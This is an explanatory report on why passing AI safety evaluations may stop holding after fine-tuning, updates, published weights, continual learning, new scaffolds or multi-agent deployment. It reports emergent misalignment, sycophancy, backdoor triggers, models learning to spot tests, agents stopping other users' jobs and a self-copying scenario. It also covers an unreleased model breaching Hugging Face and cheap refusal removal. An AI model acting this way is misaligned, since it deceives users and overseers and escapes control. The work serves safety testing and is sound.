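Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and produced correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to them. They then trained models on these answers and tested them on 44 unrelated questions. Training on wrong answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to get money, one model trained on bad advice about cars first suggested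 robbing a bank. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones, which is a problem for developers who rely on reviewers to spot bad training data.

To explain this, Wang and colleagues split the model's internal activity into many separate features and looked for those that had grown stronger after fine-tuning. One feature, active in every misaligned model they examined, corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. On this account, the model learned to play such characters from its original training text, and fine-tuning on bad advice makes it more likely to play one.

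Later work supports and extends this account. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking the relevant internal activity throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. According to a finding summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the change spreads because general misalignment is a more stable solution for training than misalignment confined to one task, and fits the data more efficiently. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced the features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did.

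Wang and colleagues found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. This is moderately reassuring if the insurer trains on its archive of letters that people wrote. The insurer has more reason to worry if it uses another AI model to write its training examples and some of them give customers wrong advice.

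Screening the training data doesn't replace testing the model, because data that passes a safety screen can still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. Experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) show that clean data can even activate poisoned data that has little effect alone.

If a test reveals the effect, it may be easy to reverse. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But the repaired model needs a broad test too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers on a standard set of questions can misbehave in different ways. The insurer's retest should include open questions far from insurance, such as what the assistant would do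 with more power, and report each kind of bad answer separately.

### Routine updates by the developer

A developer that updates its own model usually has more tests and more experience than a customer, but it can still miss a change it has no test for. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, one of a series under the same name. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

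OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks. Results from the standard automated tests generally looked good. The safety evaluations, which could block a release, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The small number of users who compared the update with the existing version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to choose between the good test results and the testers' unease, and it released the update.

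By Sunday 27 April, early use had shown that the model was not behaving as OpenAI intended. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. One of them rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

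The company then changed its release process. It added tests for sycophancy and undertook to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the measurements look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even the updates it considers subtle. (AI laboratories also have formal triggers for renewed testing, which mostly concern more dangerous capabilities.)

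Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the older safety results were wrong about malicious users. Those tests covered a different harm, so repeating them more carefully would not have caught the flattery. After a routine update, an old pass is evidence that the developer's methods have produced a model that met the standard before, which is some reason to expect the updated model to meet it too. At the least, the developer must repeat its full set of release tests on the model with all the changes combined, since testing each change alone can miss their combined effects. It should also have people compare old and new replies to the same real conversations without telling them what fault to look for. Someone who read a hundred such pairs might well have noticed the flattery.

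An insurer that rents its model has a simpler protection if the developer offers dated versions. It can keep using the version it tested, try the new one on its own e-mails, and switch after seeing the results. If its contract lets the developer replace the model without changing the name, the insurer may not know that the passing result no longer applies.

### Weights that anyone can alter

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls which version people use. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, that were labeled as derived from one of four small open models. Some of the derived models the researchers examined were intentionally unsafe, including ones whose makers had removed the refusals. No original developer could test them all, and many more people alter weights without publishing the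 result.

Removing a model's refusals is cheap. Qi and colleagues did it to GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20, using ten harmful examples and OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which altered Llama 2 models refused about 1% of unsafe instructions, whereas the originals had refused all of them. A pass that depends on refusals therefore holds only for unaltered copies, and its list of conditions should include this. The pass is still useful to a company that downloads the original model and runs it unchanged.

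Passing a capability evaluation can still support a safety claim after the model's weights are published, but only if the testers fine-tuned the model for the dangerous task, as later users will, and found that it still performed badly. A test of only the original weights is weak evidence about a model that someone has since trained on good examples of the task. The developer must do this testing before publication because it can't recall the copies afterwards. It should also require the fine-tuned model to score well below the danger threshold, since later users may have better data and methods than the testers had.

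A developer that keeps a model's weights secret also needs to run the same fine-tuning test if it wants to know what a thief could do with them. Testers can leave fine-tuning out if they only need to know whether the unaltered model is safe to offer through an API, as long as customers can't fine-tune it.

A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service keeps the weights, so it can screen customers' data, add examples of safe behaviour and test every resulting model before a customer may use it. A hostile customer may still get a harmful model past that test. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave when a request ended with three particular words. On their ordinary set of harmful requests, 4.2% of its replies got the worst score for harmfulness, compared with 63.3% when the three words were added. Passing the test is therefore stronger evidence that a fine-tuned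 model is safe when the customer had no reason to hide anything.

When a model's weights are published, the duty to test again falls in practice on whoever deploys an altered copy. Qi and colleagues suggest that licences could require safety checks before anyone releases a modified version, though they expect such terms to be hard to enforce against people who mean harm. The law may also determine who is responsible for a modified model, as an EU rule does.

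### Models that learn during use

Each of these changes produces a definite new model, which testers can compare with the old one. In *continual learning*, by contrast, the model's weights keep changing while people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, argues in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) that evaluations then lack the fixed model they rely on. Developers now train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it, so people can use the same model that testers examined. If the weights aren't frozen, people will soon be using a model whose weights differ from those tested.

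Memory doesn't have this effect. If an assistant keeps notes on a customer, the insurer can read them and delete a harmful one. Nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from the weights, which also hold the model's safety training.

The Initiative describes how a hypothetical coding assistant could change over six months without anyone attacking it. It might pick up hacking skills from security researchers with legitimate questions. It might learn that people who object to a refusal usually have a good reason for the request, and so refuse less and less. It might also learn to recognise test questions by their style and answer them more cautiously. The insurer's assistant could also come to refuse less if it learned from customers' satisfaction, because most people who complain about a refusal are not planning a fraud.

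Small risks also add up over many updates. Suppose each weekly update has a 99% chance of keeping a safe assistant safe, and no update makes an unsafe one safe. The chance that the assistant is still safe after a year is 0.99^52, or about 59%. Passing the original evaluation still supports a claim about the first week, but that support weakens for later weeks at a rate nobody has measured.

Frozen snapshots are the most practical reply to this argument. The developer lets a private copy learn, freezes it once a week, tests it and gives customers the frozen version. Customers then use the same fixed model that was tested, and continual learning becomes a series of routine updates. They lose some of the benefit, because the assistant they use is always at least a week behind. This approach may also require too much testing if each customer has a separate model. Showing that a harm rate is below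 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no harm, so 1,000 separate models would need about three million trials a week.

The Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state before it must be evaluated again. That drift is hard to measure. The models that Bakman and colleagues built went from passing to failing after a single small update, so a limit on changes to the weights guarantees little. A limit on changes in behaviour is more useful, but enforcing it requires frequent tests.

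The Initiative objects that, under continuous testing, the model would learn from the tests and might learn to pass them without being safe. Testers can prevent the model from learning directly from the tests by running them on a copy with learning switched off and then discarding the copy. But a developer that corrects the live model after each failure is still training it against the tests, so the developer also needs held-back tests.

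The Initiative also proposes separating the parts of a system that learn from the parts that keep it safe. Nobody has a dependable way to do this inside one network. A developer can get some of the benefit by putting a separate filter with frozen weights around the model, so that the filter stays the same as when it was tested. But the filter will have to screen replies from a model that has changed since that test, so testers should regularly check it on recent replies.

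The Initiative also hopes that researchers will learn to check directly whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact after an update, which could take fewer resources than testing behaviour and give an earlier warning. It concedes that mature tools for this don't exist. It wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models. A developer that introduces continual learning before those tools exist can still use snapshots, and an insurer that buys a learning assistant should ask for the date of the last tested snapshot.

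## When tools, scaffolds or prompts are changed after the evaluation

An insurer's AI assistant can behave differently from the version that passed the evaluation, even with the same model weights, if engineers give the model a browser, rewrite its instructions or let it work longer on each e-mail.

Changes like these affect safety in three ways. Some let the model take new actions, so a mistake that once led to a bad paragraph can now lead to a wrongly submitted form on someone else's website. Others change what the model reads, which includes web pages, stored notes and system prompts. Others allow more effort per task, such as more steps or attempts, which makes the system more capable, including of harm. Adding a browser does all three, because the assistant can then act on websites, read pages written by strangers, and keep searching until it finds what it needs.

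### What a test of the model alone leaves open

Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine two clinical tools built on the same model. When a clinician asks about a drug interaction, Tool A passes the question straight to the model and returns the first answer. Tool B makes the model find out the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the weights alone gives the same result for both tools, so it can't show which behaviour a hospital will get. Statisticians would call that behaviour non-identifiable from the test, because the data would look the same whichever tool the hospital used.

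The argument is sound, but it rules out less than it may seem to. It applies unless someone holds the setup and context fixed, or has grounds to treat them as irrelevant. A hospital that uses only A and B can test both, and then its results cover every setup it has. A larger set of setups is manageable too, if there is evidence of how far they differ. Let h(S) be the harm rate under setup S, and S₀ the setup that passed, with the context held fixed. If no other setup in a named set raises the harm rate by more than d, then

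h(S) ≤ h(S₀) + d, for every S in the set

The inference from one setup to another is therefore possible, but it needs a value for d, which a test of S₀ can't supply.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also hold that evidence about a model gives only an upper bound for claims about a deployed system. But a setup can make a system safer as well as less safe, and in their own example tool B behaves more carefully than the bare model.

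To show that setups matter in practice, one study kept three models fixed (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout) and changed only the system prompt. One prompt set up a plain chatbot, and the other three instructed the model, respectively, to ask clarifying questions, to propose a plan and wait for approval, and to state its confidence and explain how to check the answer. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under each prompt, which gave 180 transcripts. Two coders scored the transcripts from 0 to 2 on how well they helped the user check the answer, without knowing which prompt was used for each.

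On the 12 questions that left out needed information, the checking prompt raised Opus's average score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under every prompt. Llama scored 1.25 as a plain chatbot and 0.50 with the checking prompt, though chance could explain the differences between Llama's scores. Instructions that work on one model may therefore do nothing for another. The study is small and measured help with checking rather than harm, so it doesn't show how often a new prompt makes a safe system unsafe.

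### Grok's changed instructions

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball, as the Associated Press and others reported. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's existing review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

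In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. On 12 July, xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, saying the update had been live for about 16 hours and had restored old instructions. Some of these told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI stressed that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

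A rule to retest each new model version would not have caught either failure, since according to xAI the model had not changed. Running the altered bot on a few hundred ordinary posts would probably have exposed the May fault, which appeared in replies to posts on all sorts of subjects. Exposing the July fault might have required test posts with an extremist tone.

### What three scaffolds did to six models

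New instructions can do serious damage, as Grok shows, but most changes are less dramatic. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how ordinary scaffolds affect safety scores. Six models answered the same test items directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. Gringras registered the hypotheses before collecting the data. The four benchmarks covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy, and refusal (whether a model refuses unsafe requests but answers ones that only sound unsafe).

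In the *ReAct* scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools: a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt's own text. In the *critic* scaffold, a second copy of the model checks the first copy's answer for bias, falsehood and danger, and the first copy may then revise it. In the *map-reduce* scaffold, the model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results.

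Averaged over all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. The differences for ReAct and the critic fall within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for differences too small to matter. Map-reduce produced about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions than direct answering did.

Much of that loss occurred because three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and the model usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. In a sample of map-reduce runs, 75 of the 150 original questions showed signs of answer options, but only 8 of the 423 sub-questions did. The final call receives the original question again, but also partial answers written without the options. When Gringras restored the options for 200 items, the five models in this test together regained about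 60% of the safe answers they had lost. Opus 4.6 regained 91% and Llama 4 regained none. The change also altered the prompts in other ways, so the missing options may explain somewhat less of the loss than these figures suggest.

Offering answer options affects scores even without a scaffold. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models matched questions with and without answer options. Without options, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% and the share of unbiased answers from 94.3% to 99.2%, while scores on a general knowledge test fell by about nine points. An AI judge scored the open-ended answers and a program scored the multiple-choice ones, so the difference in scoring may account for some of the gap. When a safety score moves by five points after an update, evaluators should check whether the question format changed too.

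The averages also conceal large differences between models. The table shows each model's share of safe answers when used directly, and the change in percentage points under each scaffold:

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
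| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (three benchmarks) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8, but the average over five models changed by only 0.4 points. A better score can also hide a decline. Map-reduce raised the average refusal score by 8.4 points, but Llama's refusals of actually unsafe requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

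The wording of the prompts in a scaffold can matter more than the number of steps. Gringras ran chains of four calls that differed only in how sternly they told the model to check for bias. The mildest version changed accuracy on the bias benchmark by less than four points for every model. The sternest lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral, and models more often replied that a passage did not contain the answer when it did. An insurer that adds a strict fairness check could end up with an assistant that won't tell customers they are covered when the policy clearly says they are.

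These results support the view that a scaffold often changes little, at least if it passes the whole question to the model and adds only harmless tools. They also support testing each configuration, because nobody could have predicted Opus's fall on the sycophancy benchmark from Llama's rise. A two-point margin is far too wide for assessing rare harms. If the insurer used it as d, its upper bound would rise from 0.57% to 2.57%, or from about 1,700 harmful replies a year to about 7,700. Even that bound would be optimistic, because the margin applies to an average over models and benchmarks.

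### From answers to actions

None of the scaffolds in that comparison let the model affect anything outside the conversation. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young examine models that can. They criticize tests that describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. People often extend the results of these tests to *agents*, which are systems that take actions through tools.

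In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and that it could secretly copy itself. The model must then answer whether it would. An agent in that position would instead receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a list of files and one cheerful e-mail that mentions the update. Nobody would point out the moral question or offer two options. To copy itself, the agent would have to put together many commands, each perhaps harmless, while the scaffold prompted it to plan and it received the results of each step. A safe answer on the questionnaire predicts safe conduct only if none of these differences changes how the model behaves.

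There is some evidence that changing a model's tools, scaffold or prompts can affect how safely it behaves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. Kumar and colleagues found the same for agents that use a browser. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave standard safety training to a misaligned model, which then behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

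Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary. UK AISI's replay of the Mythos 5 attack supports the same conclusion, because the model gave good answers and still attacked. A model that endorses theft on a questionnaire still deserves investigation, but a good answer is much weaker evidence about what the model will do once it has a browser.

### More effort raises capability

Engineers usually add tools and scaffolds to make a system more capable, so a pass that depends on a low score may no longer hold after they are added. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, rose from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with an optimised one.

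Newer models seem to need less help from scaffolds with programming. On a related benchmark, *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that replacing a minimal scaffold with the more elaborate OpenHands raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 13.6 points but Claude 4 Sonnet's by only 5.5. For more recent Claude and Gemini models, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) puts the advantage of developers' own scaffolds over the best public ones at 2 to 4 points. In machine-learning engineering, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that strong models often perform worse when planners or teams of workers are added to a plain coding session. One suggested reason is that training already teaches these models to do what the scaffold used to do for them.

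A regulator shouldn't apply these small figures to other kinds of work. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which uses a test of general assistant tasks, the choice of scaffold changed a single model's score by up to 28 points, according to the summary in *Mingbird* (2026). *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes an optimised scaffold that made an agent succeed more often on the first attempt but left it less able to solve harder problems than the original scaffold did. Testers who want an upper limit on a dangerous ability should therefore test with both the old scaffold and the new one.

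Evaluation results depend on the token budget as well as the scaffold. UK AISI now describes capability as a curve over the compute used on a task rather than as a single score. It found that about 8% of its cyber tasks were solved only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Its published series on cyber ability caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, and AISI warns that both choices lower the results.

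The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. At 50 million tokens, the length of tasks the best models can handle doubles every 40 to 50 days, compared with 67 to 91 days at a lower budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. These results cover only cyber tasks, and other abilities may improve less with extra computing.

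The Decoder also reports that newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones. A developer that tests at 10 million tokens and then lets customers use 50 million has passed a capability evaluation with a weaker system than the one it sells. A larger token budget should therefore be on the list of changes that void the result.

### One agent tested, several deployed

A firm may also test one agent and then deploy several copies of it as a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. They asked each to write a program that selects intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program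 could do both, so the researchers could see which goal the agents sacrificed.

The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team of Claude Mythos Preview copies than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked differently on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Someone who knew how a single Mythos Preview agent behaved and how the team handled the news task would still have badly misjudged how the team would handle sepsis.

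Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. The manager divided the work into eight modules, and each programmer worked only on its own. Teams ran the finished program on patient data less often than single agents, noticed missed cases less often, and were less likely to try to fix them when they did. In a statistical model, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but much less of the gap on the news task.

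Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one programmer with authority to fix problems anywhere in the system. The researchers treat the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the target, which is reasonable when a missed case is fatal. They tested only Claude models.

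These results are a problem for any scheme that infers a system's safety from evaluations of its parts. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes attaching a machine-readable safety claim to each component, with the context in which it holds, and combining the claims by rule. For two models that vote on an answer, one cautious rule is to give the pair the lower of their two robustness scores. That rule would give too high a score to a team like the one that wrote the sepsis program. All nine members ran the same model, and the team did far worse than that model alone.

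Agents may also meet other people's agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents in 77 scenarios where several users share something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In the computing scenarios, one Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents that could message one another achieved 30%. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs 3.9 to 7.1 times per run without agreement, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so an evaluator who looked only at the group result would have missed the interference.

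Instructions made a large difference here too. When Paliskara and colleagues told every agent in the clinic to insist on same-day visits for urgent patients, act on information from relatives, and book before ending the call, successful bookings by Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that a single shared agent achieved. These scenarios measure service more than safety, but they show that a context can change without the deployer doing anything. If customers start using their own agents to write to the insurer, its assistant will have to deal with those agents, which the 520 prompts did not imitate.

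### Retesting the insurer's assistant

The insurer doesn't need to start again after each change. The developer's tests of what the model can do without tools still apply, because the weights are the same. The other tests depend on what has changed:

| After the insurer adds | Test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | The 520 prompts again, with web access on | The assistant can look up details it did not know, and turn a vague answer into a usable one |
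| Browser | Web pages with hidden instructions, written by skilled attackers | The original test contained no text from strangers' pages |
| Browser | Tasks on dummy websites, scored by what the assistant does | It can write a harmless reply and still send a customer's data to a website |
| Memory | The 520 prompts again, with realistic notes already stored | After the first week, few customers will write to an assistant with an empty memory |
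| Memory | Harmful requests spread over ten e-mails | The original prompts arrived one at a time |
| Memory | An invented claim number in one customer's notes, followed by e-mails from other customers | Details from one file may turn up in a reply to someone else |
| Both | A web page that plants an instruction, then an innocent e-mail a simulated week later | Neither feature can produce this failure alone |

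Repeating the 520 prompts takes little effort. Testing the sequences takes more, because the insurer needs about 300 without a failure to estimate that the failure rate is below 1%, which means writing 3,000 e-mails.

Each round should include ordinary questions about cover, to check whether the assistant has become too cautious. Engineers should also log every call to the model and confirm that the safety instructions reach it. Gringras recommends this step because a scaffold can drop part of a prompt, as map-reduce dropped the answer options.

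If the browser and the memory will be deployed together, the insurer should test them together first, and test them separately only to find the cause of a failure. Smaller edits, such as a reworded system prompt, need less testing. The release software can run a fixed sample of the 520 prompts and a few hundred past e-mails, and hold the edit back until someone has read the replies that changed.

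## How AI laboratories decide when to test again

Just as the insurer can decide which edits its release software should hold back, the companies that develop the largest models set their own rules for retesting, in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. These frameworks cover only severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, and bind only the developer, so they don't require retesting when an insurer adds a browser to a rented model.

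### The rules of three developers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but still applied it on 1 September, when it classified GPT-6 Astra as having Critical cyber capability. OpenAI has a second framework for its legal duties, but calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without added protections. The table gives DeepMind's rules as of September 2025.

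| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is a new assessment due? | Every 3–6 months for all public models; sooner for a release significantly more capable than any model already analysed | Before a release or update that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not covered by existing safeguards | At a new frontier model's first release, and for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
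| Does more training compute trigger one? | Not since 2026 | Not since 2025 | Not since 2025 |
| Do new tools? | Not by themselves | Yes, if the old reports no longer reasonably apply | Only if they add meaningful capabilities |
| What is the margin for later gains? | No fixed margin | No fixed margin; OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound on ability | An alert threshold below the critical level |
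| Does internal use count? | Yes, if the model's risks significantly exceed those already analysed | Yes, for agents that substantially advance the frontier | Yes, for large-scale use of models at the critical level for AI research |
| Do minor updates count? | Only in the next regular report | Yes, if capability rises unexpectedly | Yes, if performance rises materially |
| May an old result carry over? | Yes, if Anthropic justifies treating the models as similar | Yes, while the old reports reasonably apply | Yes, until the next round of tests |

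Anthropic is the only one of the three with a deadline in months. It has committed to publishing a *Risk Report* every three to six months, whether or not it thinks anything important has changed. Most of the other triggers depend on the developer judging that a change is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and none of these terms has a numerical threshold. The developer must also roughly estimate a new version's capabilities before deciding whether it needs a full assessment.

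A laboratory's rough idea of what a model can do may be wrong. In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning on a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which takes roughly 20% more computing. The earlier rule was as much at fault as the estimate, because a model that is more dangerous than its developer thinks is the one that most needs monitoring.

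The three companies also treat new tools differently. OpenAI says old reports may no longer apply after some changes to how it offers a model, including significant new features, customer fine-tuning and publication of the weights. Anthropic's policy has no such provision. It requires the company to track and report noteworthy changes to its protections, but a new tool may add capability without changing any protection. Anthropic partly makes up for this by testing each new model as an agent before release.

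All three rules cover some models that the public cannot use. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed. OpenAI tested Astra during development. On 7 August 2026, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days, that it could not rule out Critical capability. After more tests, it confirmed the classification on 1 September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

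### The fixed multiples that developers gave up

The early frameworks set numerical thresholds for testing again. Anthropic's first policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is the amount of computation that would have produced the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms, so it rises with better methods as well as bigger training runs. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

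Anthropic's policy also included a buffer. The tests were meant to be strict enough that a model that passed would still be below the danger threshold with six times as much effective compute. The next test was due at four times as much, which left a safety margin of 6/4, or 1.5. If every quantity could be measured, an outsider could check whether the rule was safe by dividing the buffer by the testing interval.

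In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy. It reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its methods could not predict buffers with confidence, so it had relied on rough predictions. Some tests had also left out basic ways of raising performance, such as letting the model reason step by step, and the latest round had finished three days late. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

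The company then extended the interval to six months, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well. It replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect results. It also had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, since tests chosen in advance might miss new risks. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this scheme, including the fourfold trigger, with the regular Risk Reports and the test of whether a model is "significantly more capable".

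GovAI's analysts think it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. They think whether the change does good depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on for important decisions and that the new policy's basic principle is flexibility. Anthropic replies that if one developer pauses alone, those with the weakest protections may set the pace. That is an argument for refusing to promise safeguards that would apply regardless of what competitors do, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to remove the numbers from its rules for retesting. Its better argument for removing them is that it couldn't measure the buffer.

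However, the new rule makes some breaches harder to prove. Under the old rule, a three-day delay was a clear breach, and Anthropic had to admit it. Outsiders can still count the months between Risk Reports, but they would struggle to prove that Anthropic should have called a new model "significantly" more capable.

OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review of version 2, praises its clearer account of how tests and protections fit together, but says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance.

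### How a safety margin works

A developer needs a margin because people will get more out of a model after the test than the testers did. Suppose experts consider a model dangerous if it scores at least 50 out of 100 on a test of some dangerous skill. A model scores 35, and the developer expects better tools to add 10 points before the next test in six months. The model should then reach 45, so the pass appears to cover the whole period with 5 points to spare.

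The pass fails if those 5 points run out:

| What happens before the next test | Score reached | Does the pass still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools improve as expected | 35 + 10 = 45 | Yes |
| Tools improve twice as much | 35 + 20 = 55 | No |
| Tools improve as expected, and an update to the model adds 8 | 35 + 10 + 8 = 53 | No |
| The testers had missed 7 points of existing ability | 42 + 10 = 52 | No |
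| The developer postpones the next test to 12 months | 35 + 20 = 55 | No |

The last row assumes steady gains of 10 points every six months, which would bring the model to 50 after nine months. In the other failing rows, the developer tests on schedule but still too late.

In general, if T is the danger threshold, g the gain expected before the next test and e an allowance for ability the testers missed, the highest safe score is

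A = T − g − e

A is 40 with no allowance for missed ability. If the testers might have missed 7 points, A drops to 33, and the model that scored 35 should not have passed.

An expected gain is also only an average, so the actual gain may be larger. Suppose the gain follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. A model that scores 35 then has about a 16% chance of reaching 50 before the next test. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would have to lower the limit to about 32, which again rules this model out. A developer that publishes a margin should therefore also publish the probability it accepts that the gain will exceed that margin.

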